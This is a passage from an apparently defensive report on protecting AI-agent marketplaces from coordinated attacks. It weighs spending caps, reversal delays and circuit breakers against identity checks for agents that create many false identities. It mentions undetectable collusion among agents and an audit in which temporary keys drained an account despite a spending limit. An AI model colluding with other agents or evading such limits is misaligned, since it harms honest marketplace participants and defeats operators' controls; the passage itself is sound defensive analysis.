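| Repeat when | The marketplace changes its checks or most agents change models |

### Should limits on actions come first?

There is a good case for spending the money on limiting harm instead. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that if some coordination is undetectable, a system may need to limit the worst possible harm even when nobody identifies the attacker. These limits could include spending caps, narrow permissions and delays during which a marketplace can reverse a payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends similar measures, including "circuit breakers" that stop an agent after too many actions or too much spending.

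*AgentValve* applies this idea to payments. It assumes that an attacker can create unlimited identities but can transact with honest agents only up to the capacity they extend to it. Honest agents' losses then depend on how much trust they give, not on how many false identities the attacker creates.

Limits of this kind reduce the value of an attack rather than raising its cost, as identity checks do. In the example above, suppose the marketplace holds payments for 30 days and can recover two thirds of the attacker's gain. The attack is then worth $200 instead of $600. That is below the whole 90% range of costs, so the marketplace no longer has much need for a better estimate.

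But many limits depend on counting identities. If a company lets each unfamiliar agent owe it up to $20, an attacker with 500 agents can take $10,000. A combined limit for all unfamiliar agents would prevent this but, like a group cap on votes, would let the attacker crowd out honest newcomers. *AgentValve* avoids counting identities, but it still needs a starting set of honest participants.

Limits can also fail. Xia and colleagues describe an audit that found temporary keys could drain an account despite a spending limit, because the check wrongly assumed that nothing would change between calls. Asking a person to approve every large action is not a reliable substitute, since NIST warns that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking. An attack is also hard to reverse once it spreads across several platforms. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*,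 no single operator can stop such a failure, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted everyone's transactions.

The argument for limits is weakest for votes and ratings. A marketplace can recount a vote, but it has to know which votes to leave out. It can delete 500 false reviews once it has found them, but customers may already have chosen a worse product. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues similarly distinguish reversing harm from containing it. For example, cancelling a stolen password prevents further use but does not make the password secret again.

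A company whose agents mainly make payments should therefore limit total losses first, because it can do so today without knowing who controls the other agents. A marketplace that relies on votes, ratings or free quotas has no equivalent measure, so it should start with the identity studies.
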